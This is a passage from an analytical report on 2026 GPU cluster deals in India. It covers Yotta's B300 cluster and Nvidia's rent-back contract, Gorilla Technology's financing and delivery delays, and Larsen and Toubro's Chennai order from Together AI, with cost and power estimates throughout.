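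The $2 billion figure from February probably excludes the cost of the D2 building, judging by a later estimate from Gupta. He expected to pay about $7.5 billion for 50,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs, including the network, plus $750 million to construct a 120 MW data centre, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). That is $150,000 per GPU and $6.25 million per megawatt of building. At that rate, a 60 MW building would cost $375 million. If the $2 billion also covered D2, only about $78,000 per B300 would be left for equipment, which looks low next to $150,000 for the next generation.

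In April 2026 Gorilla Technology, a company based in Britain that had joined the project, gave another figure for the same GPUs, valuing the project at about $2.8 billion. According to Digital Terminal's *Gorilla Technology and Yotta Boost India AI Infrastructure with Multi-Billion Dollar Deal*, this value rests on customer agreements. It therefore seems to measure expected income rather than the cost of the equipment, and does not show that the price had risen by 40%.

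### Nvidia's four-year contract

Nvidia's four-year DGX Cloud contract with Yotta is worth over $1 billion. Yotta presented the deal as a response to "regional and global demand growth", so DGX Cloud's customers could be in India or elsewhere.

Yotta did not say how many GPUs Nvidia's contract covers, but it pledged more than 10,000 of the 20,736 to the IndiaAI Mission, which leaves at most 10,736 for Nvidia. If Nvidia took all 10,736 for the full four years (35,040 hours) and paid exactly $1 billion, the price would be $2.66 per GPU-hour.

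Gorilla's statement in April supports an estimate close to this. According to Rediff's *Gorilla Technology Boosts AI Infrastructure Collaboration With Yotta* (2026), Nvidia was expected to account for "roughly half of the offtake", the capacity that customers agree to buy. Half the cluster is 10,368 GPUs, which gives $2.75 per GPU-hour. However, Gorilla was repeating Yotta's announcement and a CNBC report, and it had an interest in the project. If Nvidia took only 8,000 GPUs, the price would rise to $3.57.

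A price of $2.66 to $2.75 per GPU-hour would be low for a customer renting a few servers but reasonable for a very large customer. In the IndiaAI scheme, Yotta bid ₹323 an hour (about $3.39) for the B200, before any subsidy. Nvidia would pay about a fifth less than that for the newer and faster B300. Yotta's H100 contracts, worth $121 million a year in October 2025, work out to $1.69 per GPU-hour if all the GPUs are rented all the time. After adjusting for the B300's higher speed, Nvidia's price is more than a quarter lower than the H100 price.

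SemiAnalysis lists hourly figures of $2.26 per B300 for the largest cloud companies and $2.52 for neoclouds. These are probably the operators' own costs, since it lists retail prices separately. If Yotta's costs matched a typical neocloud's, it would make between 14 and 23 cents an hour on each of Nvidia's GPUs. A delay or a higher interest rate could eliminate that thin margin.

Nvidia would pay $1 billion to use half of a $2 billion cluster, roughly what that half costs. Both amounts are minimums, so the true margin could be somewhat better or worse. When the contract ends, Yotta would still own the GPUs, by then four years old. It could rent them out, but at lower prices, because newer chips would do the same work for less.

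### The other half and the IndiaAI pledge

Yotta pledged to make over 10,000 B300 GPUs available to the IndiaAI Mission, but the Mission did not commit to renting them. The release gave no price or duration, and the scheme paid nothing for idle GPUs.

Nvidia and the Mission together would take nearly all of the cluster. If Nvidia used exactly half and the Mission took its 10,000 GPUs, at most 368 would remain for Yotta's other customers. In one of Nvidia's statements, Puri wrote that capacity in the partners' data centres "will be reserved" for people building and using AI in India. This is hard to take literally in Yotta's case. It could describe the Mission's GPUs, but DGX Cloud's share would be open to demand from abroad.

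If Yotta borrowed 70% of the $2 billion at 10% interest and repaid it in equal amounts over four years, it would owe about $442 million a year. Electricity for 50 MW would add about $35 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nvidia's contract would bring in $250 million a year, so the Mission's half would have to bring in about $227 million a year to cover the rest.

If Yotta rented out the other 10,368 GPUs at the B200's price of $3.39 an hour, they would earn $308 million a year in constant use. Yotta would need to keep them rented about 74% of the time to cover its loan and electricity, before paying staff or any return to shareholders. If only a fifth were in use, as on the Mission's portal in March 2026, they would earn about $62 million a year, and Yotta would be $165 million short every year.

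The interest rate, loan size and power price are assumptions, and a longer loan would lower the yearly payments. But Nvidia's contract would not pay for the whole cluster under any reasonable assumptions.

### Is Nvidia renting back its own chips?

Critics describe such deals as circular. A chip company sells GPUs to a small cloud company, then rents some of them back, and the cloud company uses the promised rent to borrow the money for the purchase. The chip company reports strong sales, but part of the demand is its own. Roughly half of Yotta's purchase is not evidence of independent demand for GPUs in India.

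The timing also favours Nvidia, which receives payment for the chips at or near delivery and pays the rent over four years. Its profit margins increase the benefit. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the three months to 26 July 2026 lists gross profit of $72.1 billion and cost of revenue of $24.1 billion, so Nvidia kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales before its other expenses. If $1.4 billion of Yotta's investment went to Nvidia for GPUs and network equipment, the gross profit would be about $1.05 billion, enough to pay the minimum rent for all four years. Nvidia would then have the use of half the cluster for roughly what it cost to make the chips.

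Yotta's $1 billion contract is about 3% of the $29 billion in cloud service agreements that Nvidia had at the end of the same quarter, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*. It is also less than one day of Nvidia's revenue in the following quarter, when sales were $115.8 billion. Nvidia does not need Yotta's order to make its results look good, so the argument that such deals are circular has to rest on many of them together.

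Some of the totals in the press exaggerate the problem, because the largest part of Nvidia's commitments is for supplies. In the July quarter, supply commitments came to $279 billion, mostly for memory chips, nearly ten times as much as the cloud agreements. The title of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* suggests that the whole amount serves to control demand. In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

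The main argument for the contract is that the cluster might not be built without it. A bank can judge whether Nvidia, one of the world's most profitable companies, will pay a bill more easily than it can judge whether Indian start-ups will want 20,736 GPUs in 2029. In the example above, income of $250 million a year for four years, minus the cost of electricity for half the cluster, would repay a loan of about $740 million at 10% interest. Yotta would have had great difficulty borrowing that much against the Mission's pledge alone, so without the contract the pledged GPUs would probably not have been installed either.

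Nvidia has been fairly open about its motive. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, it warned that a shortage of data centres, energy or capital among its customers could reduce its own revenue. Jon Peddie Research quoted Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, describing the company's commitments to suppliers, infrastructure and partners as a way to benefit from future growth. Jensen Huang, who was still chief executive in February, said in Yotta's release that capacity in India would strengthen Nvidia's position in the region. He had resigned by the time of the November results, which *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) covered.

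The contract also gives Nvidia computing capacity it can use, expanding a service it already ran on Yotta's GPUs. If DGX Cloud's customers or Nvidia's own researchers keep the new GPUs busy, Nvidia is an ordinary large tenant that also sold the equipment. If the GPUs stand idle, the rent is in effect a discount on the chips, paid in instalments. Yotta's announcement describes what Nvidia will spend but not what it will run, so it doesn't show which will happen.

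The arrangement concentrates risk. GfxSpeak notes that such commitments secure demand and capacity for Nvidia but expose it to its partners' financial troubles. If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and still owe rent on capacity it could not resell. Yotta would face the same drop in demand for the other half of the cluster, where it has no guaranteed income.

Yotta did not publish the terms that determine how well the contract protects it and its lenders. The most important is whether Nvidia must pay for GPUs it does not use. Another is whether Nvidia can reduce its payments or end the contract if the cluster opens late. By April, Gorilla was giving 30 September as the deployment's completion date, a month after Yotta's original deadline.

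## Yotta from March to December 2026: financing, delivery and the next order

Yotta missed its August deadline. None of the 20,736 B300s had arrived when executives of Gorilla Technology, the hardware supplier, spoke at an investor conference in the autumn. They expected deliveries to begin in early October and finish by the end of the year. In early December there was still no public confirmation that any of these GPUs were running. Yotta had meanwhile said it was ordering another 95,000 GPUs, but the building it had chosen to house them did not have enough power for them all.

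### From announcement to order

Gorilla is based in London and listed on Nasdaq. According to the investment newsletter eaapartners, it described itself as a provider of security and smart-city technology until 2025, when it began to present itself as a builder of AI data centres. Its revenue in 2025 was $101 million.

Gorilla's work with Yotta began with a smaller project. On 16 March, Yotta (2026) reported that the two companies had signed binding agreements for about 640 servers with more than 5,000 GPUs. Gorilla expected the agreements to bring in over $500 million in revenue in five years. Each server holds eight B200s, for a total of 5,120. Business Today (2026) reported that Gorilla would supply the servers "through a long-term commercial model" and that Yotta would operate them at NM1, its data centre in Navi Mumbai.

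On 29 April Gorilla Technology (2026) added 20,736 B300s, due by 30 September, and valued the contracts for them at about $2.8 billion. ChannelDrive's *Gorilla Technology Expands its AI Infra Collaboration with Yotta* makes clear that these GPUs are in addition to the 640 servers. They are almost certainly the same GPUs that Yotta announced in February, since both the number and Nvidia's four-year commitment match.

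The best evidence of an actual order is Gorilla Technology's (2026) announcement on 2 June that it had closed a deal worth about $2 billion with Supermicro for all 20,736 B300s, the 5,120 B200s, and the network and related equipment. Supermicro is the server maker whose standard units fit Yotta's total exactly. The order came three and a half months after the February announcement and less than three months before Yotta had said the cluster would be running.

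### What had arrived

The smaller project also ran late. According to Rediff, Gorilla expected in April that the B200 deliveries would finish by the end of July. On 8 September, Gorilla Technology (2026) announced that the Yotta programme was moving "into Physical Execution", which suggests that the work was just starting.

Gorilla's chief executive, Jay Chandan, told the investor conference that the company had completed one of four phases of the B200 project, which would be about 1,280 GPUs if the phases were equal. He said Gorilla expected to deliver the rest by early or mid-October, and that the B300s would follow in blocks of roughly 5,000 (Ryder, *Gorilla Technology Targets $500M Revenue as Asia AI GPU Deployments Accelerate*, 1 October 2026).

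Gorilla wants its share price to rise and has little reason to invent a delay, so Chandan's account is good evidence that no B300s were on site by the August date. It is much weaker evidence that the blocks arrived on time afterwards. The table gives the latest known stage of each group of GPUs.

| GPUs | Announced | Ordered | Delivered | Live | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 B200s | March 2026 | By June 2026 | One of four phases by about the end of September; the rest due by mid-October | No confirmation | Ryder |
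| 20,736 B300s | February 2026 | June 2026 | Due from early October to the end of December; no confirmed count | No confirmation | Ryder |
| 45,000 GB300s | August 2026 | "In the process" in August; no evidence of a signed order | Due March to June 2027 | Due May to August 2027 | Business Standard |
| 50,000 Vera Rubins | August 2026 | "In the process" in August; no evidence of a signed order | Due March to June 2027 | Due May to August 2027 | Business Standard |

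The table excludes the "over 10,000" GPUs that Yotta counted as live in February. It also excludes the 8,000 that Yotta expected to switch on within the following quarter, because those were probably B200s and may include Gorilla's. If they do include Gorilla's, more than half of the 8,000 also missed the expected date.

Even if Yotta received all its GPUs in December, the cluster might not be working by the end of the month. ESDS, another Indian company, was installing B300s in Sydney at the same time. Makhana Mornings' *ESDS's Sydney GPUs* (2026) reported that all 8,208 were in place by 21 November but still in final testing, that ESDS expected to hand the system over in mid-December, and that billing would start in January. The customer accepts the cluster as a whole, and a bad cable or badly configured switch can slow every job that runs across the machines even if each chip works perfectly.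 Engineers find such faults only by running large jobs.

ESDS therefore allowed more than three weeks between installation and handover, and more time before any income. If Yotta needed the same time for a final block of GPUs that arrived at the end of December, the complete cluster would open in late January 2027 at the earliest, about five months late. Yotta can rent out the first 5,000 GPUs while it waits for the rest. Under Epoch AI's 80% rule, the cluster would count as existing once about 16,600 GPUs were available.

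Gorilla's forecasts suggest that it was not counting on an early start either. In its results of 19 November, Gorilla Technology (2026) repeated a revenue target of $450 million to $500 million for 2027. Chandan had valued the B300 contracts at $2.5 billion to $2.6 billion, which is at least $500 million a year if spread evenly over five years. The B200s should add about $100 million a year, and Gorilla also has other projects and an older software business. The target may be lower than the combined total because much of Yotta's hardware will start earning only partway through 2027. The contracts could also run for longer than five years, or Gorilla could record only part of their value as revenue.

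### How to pay for $2 billion of GPUs

Few companies could buy a cluster of this size with their own cash. The money usually comes from several places:

- **Equity.** Shareholders put in money that the company never has to repay, and they take the first losses. Selling shares to the public is one way to raise it. Yotta had planned to do that in New York before it decided to list in India instead.
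- **Loans secured on the GPUs.** If the borrower stops paying, the lender can seize the chips and sell them. Chips lose value quickly, so lenders usually want their money back within a few years.
- **Customer contracts.** These bring in no cash at the start unless the customer pays in advance, but they make it easier to borrow.
- **A partner's equipment.** Another company buys the hardware and charges the operator for it over time. The operator then needs much less capital, and the partner keeps part of the profit.

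Suppose a company buys $100 million of hardware with $20 million of equity and an $80 million loan at 10% interest, repaid in equal payments of about $25 million a year over four years. If the cluster opens six months late, the company owes $4 million in interest, equal to a fifth of its equity, before any customer pays. A delay therefore hurts a GPU company with this much debt more than a business that owns its machines outright.

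Yotta appears to have relied heavily on its partner, Gorilla. In its February release, Yotta described the cluster as "an investment exceeding $2 billion" without saying whose. By June, Gorilla rather than Yotta was announcing a deal with the server maker. Gorilla also spent about $218 million of cash on property and equipment between July and September, and it expects to earn its income from the B200s over five years. This suggests that Gorilla owns all or much of the hardware and that Yotta pays to use it.

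If Gorilla had sold $2.5 billion of servers outright to Yotta and booked the sale on delivery, its revenue for late 2026 would have been in the billions of dollars. But it forecast "at least" $200 million for the whole year, and had already reported about $148 million for the first nine months. However, Gorilla attributed its record third quarter to more deliveries to customers, so it may have sold some equipment outright.

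### Where Gorilla gets the money

The Supermicro deal is worth about 20 times Gorilla's 2025 revenue. According to eaapartners, Gorilla raised $107 million in the second quarter of 2026 to buy GPUs, through a convertible note (a loan that the lender can exchange for shares). That would pay for about 5% of the order. Gorilla spent $218 million in the third quarter, equal to about 11% of the order, but some of that money may have gone to its projects in Thailand or Indonesia.

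The rest has to come from lenders, customers who pay in advance, or Supermicro, if it agrees to wait for payment. Gorilla's spending is a poor measure of deliveries. At the average price in the June deal, $218 million would buy about 2,800 GPUs, but Gorilla could have paid deposits on chips that had not been delivered, or received chips it had not yet paid for.

Bruce Bower, Gorilla Technology's finance chief, told the conference, "We do not move a finger without a customer." The final customer for half of the B300s is Nvidia, which can pay. The other half depends mainly on Yotta's pledge to the IndiaAI Mission, but the Mission has not committed to renting the GPUs. In March, Gorilla cited a pledge of 9,216 GPUs as a reason to join India's AI programme, fewer than the "over 10,000" in Yotta's February release.

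Bower also said that Gorilla's revenue depends on equipment being delivered, configured, accepted and placed into billing. If Yotta starts paying only after it accepts the machines, Gorilla bears most of the cost of the delay. Yotta would then avoid an interest bill like the one in the example above, but it would still lose the rent it had expected from August.

### What Yotta pays, and what is left

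The press has reported four different sums for the size of this project, and adding them would count the same GPUs several times.

| Date | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Over $2 billion | Investment in the 20,736-GPU cluster | Yotta |
| April 2026 | About $2.8 billion | Value of the contracts for the B300s | Gorilla Technology |
| June 2026 | About $2 billion | Hardware for the B300s and B200s together | Gorilla Technology |
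| October 2026 | $2.5 billion to $2.6 billion | Value of the contracts for the B300s | Ryder |

Rediff wrote that Gorilla was "investing" the $2.8 billion, which confuses what Gorilla expects to receive with what it has to spend. The value of the contracts then fell by 7 to 11% in five months. Gorilla may have agreed to a lower price or changed how it counts the value.

The June figure is the most useful because it is close to an actual purchase price, at about $77,000 per GPU including the network. If a B200 costs a fifth less than a B300, the B300s come to about $80,000 each, or $1.67 billion for all 20,736. Yotta's "over $2 billion" would then leave at least $330 million for other costs, which is close to the $375 million estimated earlier for a 60 MW building. The Supermicro deal therefore makes it more likely that the February figure included the building, although the comparison with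 the price of Nvidia's next generation had suggested that it did not.

It also shows what Gorilla might earn. Borrowing $1.67 billion at 10% and repaying it over four years would cost $2.1 billion in all. With contracts worth $2.5 billion or more, Gorilla would have at least $400 million left for other costs and profit, if it could borrow at that rate and everybody paid.

Yotta's own position is easier to judge for the B200s because the length of the contract is known. Over $500 million for 5,120 GPUs over five years is at least $2.23 per GPU-hour, and Yotta's price for a B200 in the IndiaAI scheme is about $3.39. If Yotta owes the full amount whether or not the GPUs are in use, it would have to keep them rented about two-thirds of the time at that price just to pay Gorilla. That is far above the rate of use on the Mission's portal in March, and Yotta also has to pay for electricity and staff.

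Yotta's margin on the B300s depends on how long it has to pay Gorilla, which neither company has published. If Yotta owes Gorilla $2.5 billion over four years, each GPU costs it $3.44 an hour; over five years, each costs $2.75. Nvidia's minimum payment for half the cluster works out to about $2.75 per GPU-hour. On those figures, even with five years to pay, Yotta would make no profit from Nvidia, its largest customer, and Nvidia's contract would end a year before Yotta's payments did.

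A more reassuring possibility is that the total may be what Nvidia and other users will pay, to be shared between Gorilla and Yotta, since Gorilla based its valuation on "the relevant customer agreements". Nvidia's half would then be about $1.3 billion, which fits Yotta's description of a contract worth "over $1 billion". Yotta would still have to find customers willing to pay as much for the other half.

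### The order for 95,000 more

On 27 August, days before the deadline for the B300 cluster, Sunil Gupta told Business Standard that Yotta was "in the process of ordering" 50,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, the denser alternative to its B300 servers. Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, pairs a new GPU, Rubin, with a new central processor, Vera. Gupta expected the chips to arrive between about March and June 2027, and a new 120 MW building in Delhi, D4, to go live between May and August.

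The newspaper's headline called this India's largest AI chip deal, but the article describes it as unfinished and contrasts it with another Indian company's binding order for 9,000 Rubins. *Yotta's $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India's AI Race*, a trade-press article from Compute Forecast dated 1 September, also stresses that procurement was still under way. There is no evidence that Yotta has signed since then. This report classes the 95,000 GPUs as announced but not ordered, like the 16,000 that Gupta planned to buy in 2024.

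Gupta's estimate of $7.5 billion, including networking, works out to $150,000 per Rubin GPU, nearly twice the average price in the Supermicro deal. Business Standard says Rubin has 3.5 times Blackwell's training performance and runs models five times as fast. If those multiples held in practice, Yotta would pay a little over half as much per unit of training work as it does now, so the price is plausible for a new chip in short supply. But the multiples probably assume favourable conditions, and a smaller gain would quickly shrink the saving. The article also gives a memory speed of over 1,500 terabytes a second, which must describe a whole cabinet. That is about 21 terabytes a second for each of the cabinet's 72 GPUs, compared with 8 for a B300.

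Gupta tied the $7.5 billion to the Rubins, although Compute Forecast at one point describes it as the value of the whole GPU and networking package. Divided by 95,000, the sum comes to $79,000 per GPU, which by coincidence is almost exactly what Gorilla's deal with Supermicro implies. But an average that low would be odd for an order in which more than half the chips are of a newer and costlier type.

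If we take Gupta at his word, the GB300s cost extra, but he gave no price for them. The two Blackwell figures from 2026 suggest $77,000 to $96,000 each, so they would cost $3.5 billion to $4.3 billion in total. Including the $750 million for construction, the whole plan would need about $12 billion, six times Yotta's February investment. The February cluster ran months late even though Nvidia was a customer for half its capacity and a partner was buying the hardware. Gupta named no customer, lender or partner for the new cluster.

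### Can 120 MW run 95,000 GPUs?

Dividing 120 MW equally among 95,000 GPUs gives each 1.26 kilowatts. A B300 chip uses 1.2 kilowatts, which leaves almost nothing for the processors, fans, network, storage and cooling around it. By the earlier estimates for the February cluster, each B300 needs about 2 kilowatts of computing equipment, or 2.4 to 2.8 kilowatts with cooling and electrical losses. The 45,000 GB300s would take about 90 MW before cooling and electrical losses. That would leave 30 MW for the 50,000 Rubins, or 600 watts each, which is less than an H100 uses.

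The 120 MW might be enough for 50,000 Rubins on their own, since it would allow 2.4 kilowatts for each. If it has to supply the whole building, they fit only if a Rubin needs no more power than a B300 and the cooling is very efficient. If it covers only the computing equipment, each Rubin could use a fifth more power than a B300. But the power ratings of Nvidia's chips have been rising, from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,200 for the B300. Another large increase would put 50,000 Rubins over the limit even if the 120 MW covers only the computing equipment.

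D4 is therefore big enough for most of the Rubins, and perhaps all of them, but the GB300s would have to go elsewhere. They would not fit in D2, which the February cluster nearly fills. Yotta plans 250 MW for its whole Greater Noida campus. If D4 is part of that campus, D2 and D4 would use 180 MW, leaving 70 MW, which is too little for 45,000 GB300s. Yotta would have to put some in Navi Mumbai or buy fewer.

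On this timetable, Yotta would also miss its February target of more than 80,000 GPUs by the 2027 financial year, which ends on 31 March, unless it finds chips elsewhere. The GPUs live in February, the 8,000 due next and the 20,736 B300s add up to about 39,000, or 44,000 if Gorilla's B200s are separate from the 8,000. Adding the 45,000 GB300s would bring the total just above the target, but on Gupta's schedule they would only begin to arrive in March and would go live in May at the earliest. If Yotta signed the order, found a place for every chip and kept to its dates, it would pass 80,000 a few months late and have more than 130,000 GPUs by the end of August 2027.

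## Larsen and Toubro and E2E Networks, February to November 2026

Larsen and Toubro began the year without a GPU count. By late November it had customers for much or all of a 10,000-GPU cluster in Chennai, which it hoped to commission in January 2027. E2E had about a tenth as many GPUs in the same data centre, but its customers could already use them.

### A gigawatt plan that started with 70 MW

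In February Larsen and Toubro announced a "proposed venture" to build gigawatt-scale AI infrastructure, starting in Chennai and Mumbai. In Chennai, where it has a 300-acre campus, it would expand the GPU clusters in its data centre to "up to 30 MW". In Mumbai it would use a 40 MW data centre that was still under construction. The two sites total up to 70 MW, or 7% of a gigawatt, and the company set no date for the rest. The chairman, S. N. Subrahmanyan, mentioned "the investment" but gave no amount.

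At the 2.4 to 2.8 kilowatts per GPU estimated for Yotta's cluster, 70 MW would run 25,000 to 29,000 GPUs, somewhat more than in that cluster. A full gigawatt would run about 360,000 to 420,000.

During the summit the group also signed a memorandum with the state of Gujarat to explore a 250 MW data centre at Dholera. Angel One's *L&T Vyoma Signs ₹25,000 Crore MoU* (2026) put the investment at ₹25,000 crore, or about $10.5 million per megawatt. Filling a megawatt with B300s would cost roughly $30 million at the prices Yotta's supplier paid, so the Dholera budget probably covers the building and its power supply but few of the computers. This project is separate from the first phase of the Chennai campus, which is also planned at 250 MW.

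Larsen and Toubro's own text on the February plan describes Nvidia's role as that of a supplier, providing chips, networking, software and reference designs. It doesn't mention Nvidia buying shares or putting in money. Some papers nevertheless called the plan a joint venture with Nvidia, an arrangement in which two companies own a third and share its profits. Consistent with Larsen and Toubro's text, Informist's *L&T partners with Nvidia to build gigawatt-scale AI factory infrastructure* (2026) distinguished the partnership with Nvidia from a proposed venture under the IndiaAI Mission, which others had treated as one.

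### E2E's 1,024 GPUs

The February announcements included a cluster of 1,024 B200 GPUs that E2E had bought in January. Computer Weekly reported that the cluster would run on E2E's TIR platform in Larsen and Toubro's Chennai data centre. On 29 May, E2E described a B200 cluster on TIR as newly deployed.

The supplier's deal gives a rough idea of what E2E's cluster might cost. If a B200 costs a fifth less than a B300, the deal implies a price of about $64,000 per B200, including its share of the network. At that price, 1,024 B200s would cost about $66 million (₹630 crore). E2E bought five months earlier and in a much smaller quantity, so it may have paid a different price.

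A purchase of this size can raise a small cloud company's revenue while cutting its profit. The company spreads the cost of the machines over their expected life as a yearly expense called depreciation, which starts when the machines are ready for use, even if no one rents them. Over five years, ₹630 crore of hardware adds ₹126 crore a year in depreciation. Renting out all 1,024 GPUs around the clock at ₹323 an hour each, the B200 price in the IndiaAI scheme, would bring in ₹290 crore a year.

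| Share of hours rented | Yearly revenue | Revenue minus depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | ₹58 crore | –₹68 crore |
| 50% | ₹145 crore | ₹19 crore |
| 80% | ₹232 crore | ₹106 crore |

These estimates are based on market prices rather than E2E's accounts, and they exclude electricity, staff, interest and rent for the space in Chennai. Even without those costs, E2E would need to rent out about 43% of the hours to cover depreciation. Because the cluster was new in May, it probably had little effect on E2E's results for the year to March 2026. The first full quarter with both the income and the depreciation was July to September.

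Larsen and Toubro has an interest in those results as a shareholder. In November 2024 it agreed to buy about a fifth of E2E for roughly ₹1,400 crore, mostly in newly issued shares, which gave E2E cash to spend on GPUs. A holding of that size gives Larsen and Toubro influence over E2E, but not control of the company or ownership of its GPUs. The group also houses E2E's cluster, and under the February memorandum its data centre business might supply GPUs for E2E to rent out.

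### Vyoma.AI and LTN Compute

Larsen and Toubro launched its data centre business in 2024 as L&T-Cloudfiniti and renamed it Vyoma in November 2025 (Larsen and Toubro, 2025). Venture Intelligence's *L&T to transfer data centre and cloud biz to group firm Vyoma.AI* gives its revenue for the year to March 2026 as ₹36.6 crore, or less than $4 million. On an investor call on 28 July, the group's finance chief, P. Ramakrishnan, still listed data centres among its "newly incubated businesses" and had no figure yet for the year's capital spending, according to the transcript, *Larsen & Toubro Limited Q1 FY '27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026).

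Two weeks later, on 11 August, Larsen and Toubro agreed to move the business into a subsidiary, Vyoma.AI, for ₹1,400 crore, about 38 times the business's yearly revenue. Free Press Journal reported that Larsen and Toubro owned all of Vyoma.AI and would take payment in new shares of the subsidiary, at a value set by an independent valuer. Because the deal is within the group, the price is a poor guide to what an outsider would pay. The deal is unrelated to the group's earlier agreement to buy a stake in E2E for a similar sum.

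Indian Infrastructure's *L&T to divest data centre and cloud services business to Vyoma* (2026) described the buyer as recently incorporated and gave 31 October as the deadline for completion. "Divest" is misleading, since the transfer would not reduce Larsen and Toubro's ownership of the business. As a separate company, Vyoma.AI could more easily borrow against its own customer contracts, or sell shares to an outside investor, without involving the group's construction business. Larsen and Toubro did not announce plans to do either.

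In August Larsen and Toubro described LTN Compute, the company that would run the GPUs, as a subsidiary of Vyoma.AI, but did not say it was wholly owned. A subsidiary can have other shareholders as long as the parent keeps control, so LTN Compute could still be a joint venture in which Nvidia holds a minority stake. Larsen and Toubro mentioned no such stake in its February or August announcement. LTN Compute's list of shareholders would show whether Nvidia has one.

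The "N" in the name isn't good evidence for Nvidia either, because LTN may stand for "L&T Network". On 11 August Larsen and Toubro also agreed to move a tiny company called L&T Network Services, which the group shortens to LTNSPL, into Vyoma.AI for ₹30 crore.

### The order from Together AI

On 13 August Larsen and Toubro told the stock exchanges that LTN Compute had won an order from Together AI, an American company that rents out GPUs and runs open AI models for developers. The announcement, *Larsen & Toubro Secures Mega Order* (2026), describes an AI factory in Chennai with capacity for 10,000 B300s to train and fine-tune models and run them for users.

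Larsen and Toubro defines a "mega" order as one worth ₹10,000 crore to ₹15,000 crore. The company seldom publishes exact order values and instead uses five size classes, from "Significant", which starts at ₹1,000 crore, to "Ultra-Mega", above ₹15,000 crore. Business Standard's *Larsen and Toubro secures AI data centre order* (2026) converted the mega range to $1.05 billion to $1.57 billion and put the upper figure in its headline. Even the lowest value in that range is more than 270 times the data centre business's revenue in the previous financial year, although the money will come in over several years.

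For a construction group, an "order" is a contract it has won from a customer, not a purchase from a supplier. Larsen and Toubro did not mention buying any chips in its August announcement. Together AI's commitment is evidence of demand for the cluster and makes a chip purchase much more likely, but it does not show that hardware is on its way to Chennai.

Larsen and Toubro can afford the chips far more easily than Yotta's supplier, Gorilla Technology, whose hardware deal was worth about 20 times its yearly revenue. At the $80,000 per chip estimated from Gorilla's deal, 10,000 B300s would cost $800 million, or about ₹7,600 crore. That is less than two quarters' profit for Larsen and Toubro at its April to June level of ₹4,100 crore. The rating agency Moody's had just rated the group's debt two notches above the Indian government's.

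It would still be a large commitment for a new line of business. The Indian rating agency ICRA says the group plans to invest a total of ₹40,000 crore to ₹45,000 crore over five years in property, electronics, green energy, data centres and semiconductors. One cluster of 10,000 GPUs would take 17 to 19% of that total. Ramakrishnan had warned investors in July that the group's income from its cash reserves would fall once it began spending on projects such as data centres.

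### What $105,000 per GPU pays for

Dividing the August order by 10,000 GPUs gives $105,000 to $157,000 each. This is what a customer will pay Larsen and Toubro over the life of a contract. It isn't comparable with Yotta's investment of about $96,000 per GPU, or the $80,000 that Yotta's supplier seems to be paying, because those figures are the cost of buying equipment.

Together AI's payments have to cover much more than chips. Larsen and Toubro listed the data centre, network, fast storage and system operations as parts of the package. Electricity for 10,000 B300s would cost around $18 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The payments also have to cover interest and leave a profit.

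An hourly price would be more useful, but calculating it requires the length of the contract, which Larsen and Toubro did not publish. The prices in the table are calculated on the assumption that the order covers all 10,000 GPUs and that Together AI pays for every hour.

| Length of contract | Price per GPU-hour at ₹10,000 crore | Price per GPU-hour at ₹15,000 crore |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $4.00 | $5.97 |
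| Four years | $3.00 | $4.48 |
| Five years | $2.40 | $3.58 |

Nvidia's contract with Yotta works out to about $2.75 an hour, and SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 costs a typical neocloud $2.52 an hour. A five-year contract at the bottom of the band would therefore probably lose money. The other combinations are possible, although a large customer would be unlikely to pay nearly $6 an hour for three years.

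Under a four-year contract, the outcome depends heavily on where the order's value falls within the band. If Larsen and Toubro borrowed the $800 million at 10% and repaid it in equal amounts over the four years, it would pay the lender about $1.01 billion. Electricity would add a little over $70 million, bringing the total to slightly more than the order's minimum value. At the maximum value, the company would have about $490 million left for the building, staff and profit. With its good credit rating, the group could probably borrow at a lower rate, which would improve both results.

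### The 30 MW building and the 52 MW building

Larsen and Toubro aimed to commission the cluster in January 2027, according to Makhana Mornings' *L&T Chennai AI order* (2026), which cites October remarks by the company's management. In late October, Vyoma.AI held a groundbreaking ceremony for a liquid-cooled 52 MW building on the Chennai campus. Three months is too short to build and equip a data centre of that size, so the first 10,000 GPUs must go somewhere else.

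E2E's B200s are presumably in the building in the February plan. Technuter's *Vyoma.AI Breaks Ground on 52 MW AI-Ready Data Center in Chennai* (2026) reported that the campus already hosted AI clusters in an operational 30 MW facility. "Operational" describes the building, so 30 MW of GPUs were not necessarily running.

The cluster should only just fit. With cooling, 10,000 B300s would need 24 to 28 MW and E2E's cluster perhaps another 3 MW, for a total of 27 to 31 MW. If the 30 MW covers only computing equipment, not cooling, the two clusters would use about 22 MW of it. Either way, Larsen and Toubro could not add a second cluster of 10,000 in Chennai until it opened the new building, which could hold roughly 19,000 to 22,000 B300s.

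The group's 30 MW and 52 MW data centre buildings are both part of its Chennai campus, which it hopes to expand to a gigawatt.

| Capacity | What it measures | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | Chennai campus at full size | Aim, no date | Larsen and Toubro |
| 250 MW | First phase of the Chennai campus | Design | Larsen and Toubro |
| 52 MW | New building in Chennai | Groundbreaking in October 2026 | Technuter |
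| 30 MW | Existing building in Chennai | Operational | Technuter |
| 40 MW | Building in Mumbai | Under construction in February 2026 | Larsen and Toubro |
| 250 MW | Dholera, Gujarat | Memorandum to explore a project | Angel One |

Larsen and Toubro also advertises "power infrastructure readiness of 150 MVA" in Chennai. A megavolt-ampere (MVA) is a unit of capacity for electrical equipment such as transformers, and 150 MVA can deliver at most 150 MW. That is enough for the two buildings, which total 82 MW, even if cooling adds 40%. It is too little for the 250 MW first phase, which is a quarter of the planned gigawatt, so the company will need more power equipment to finish that phase.

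### The November order

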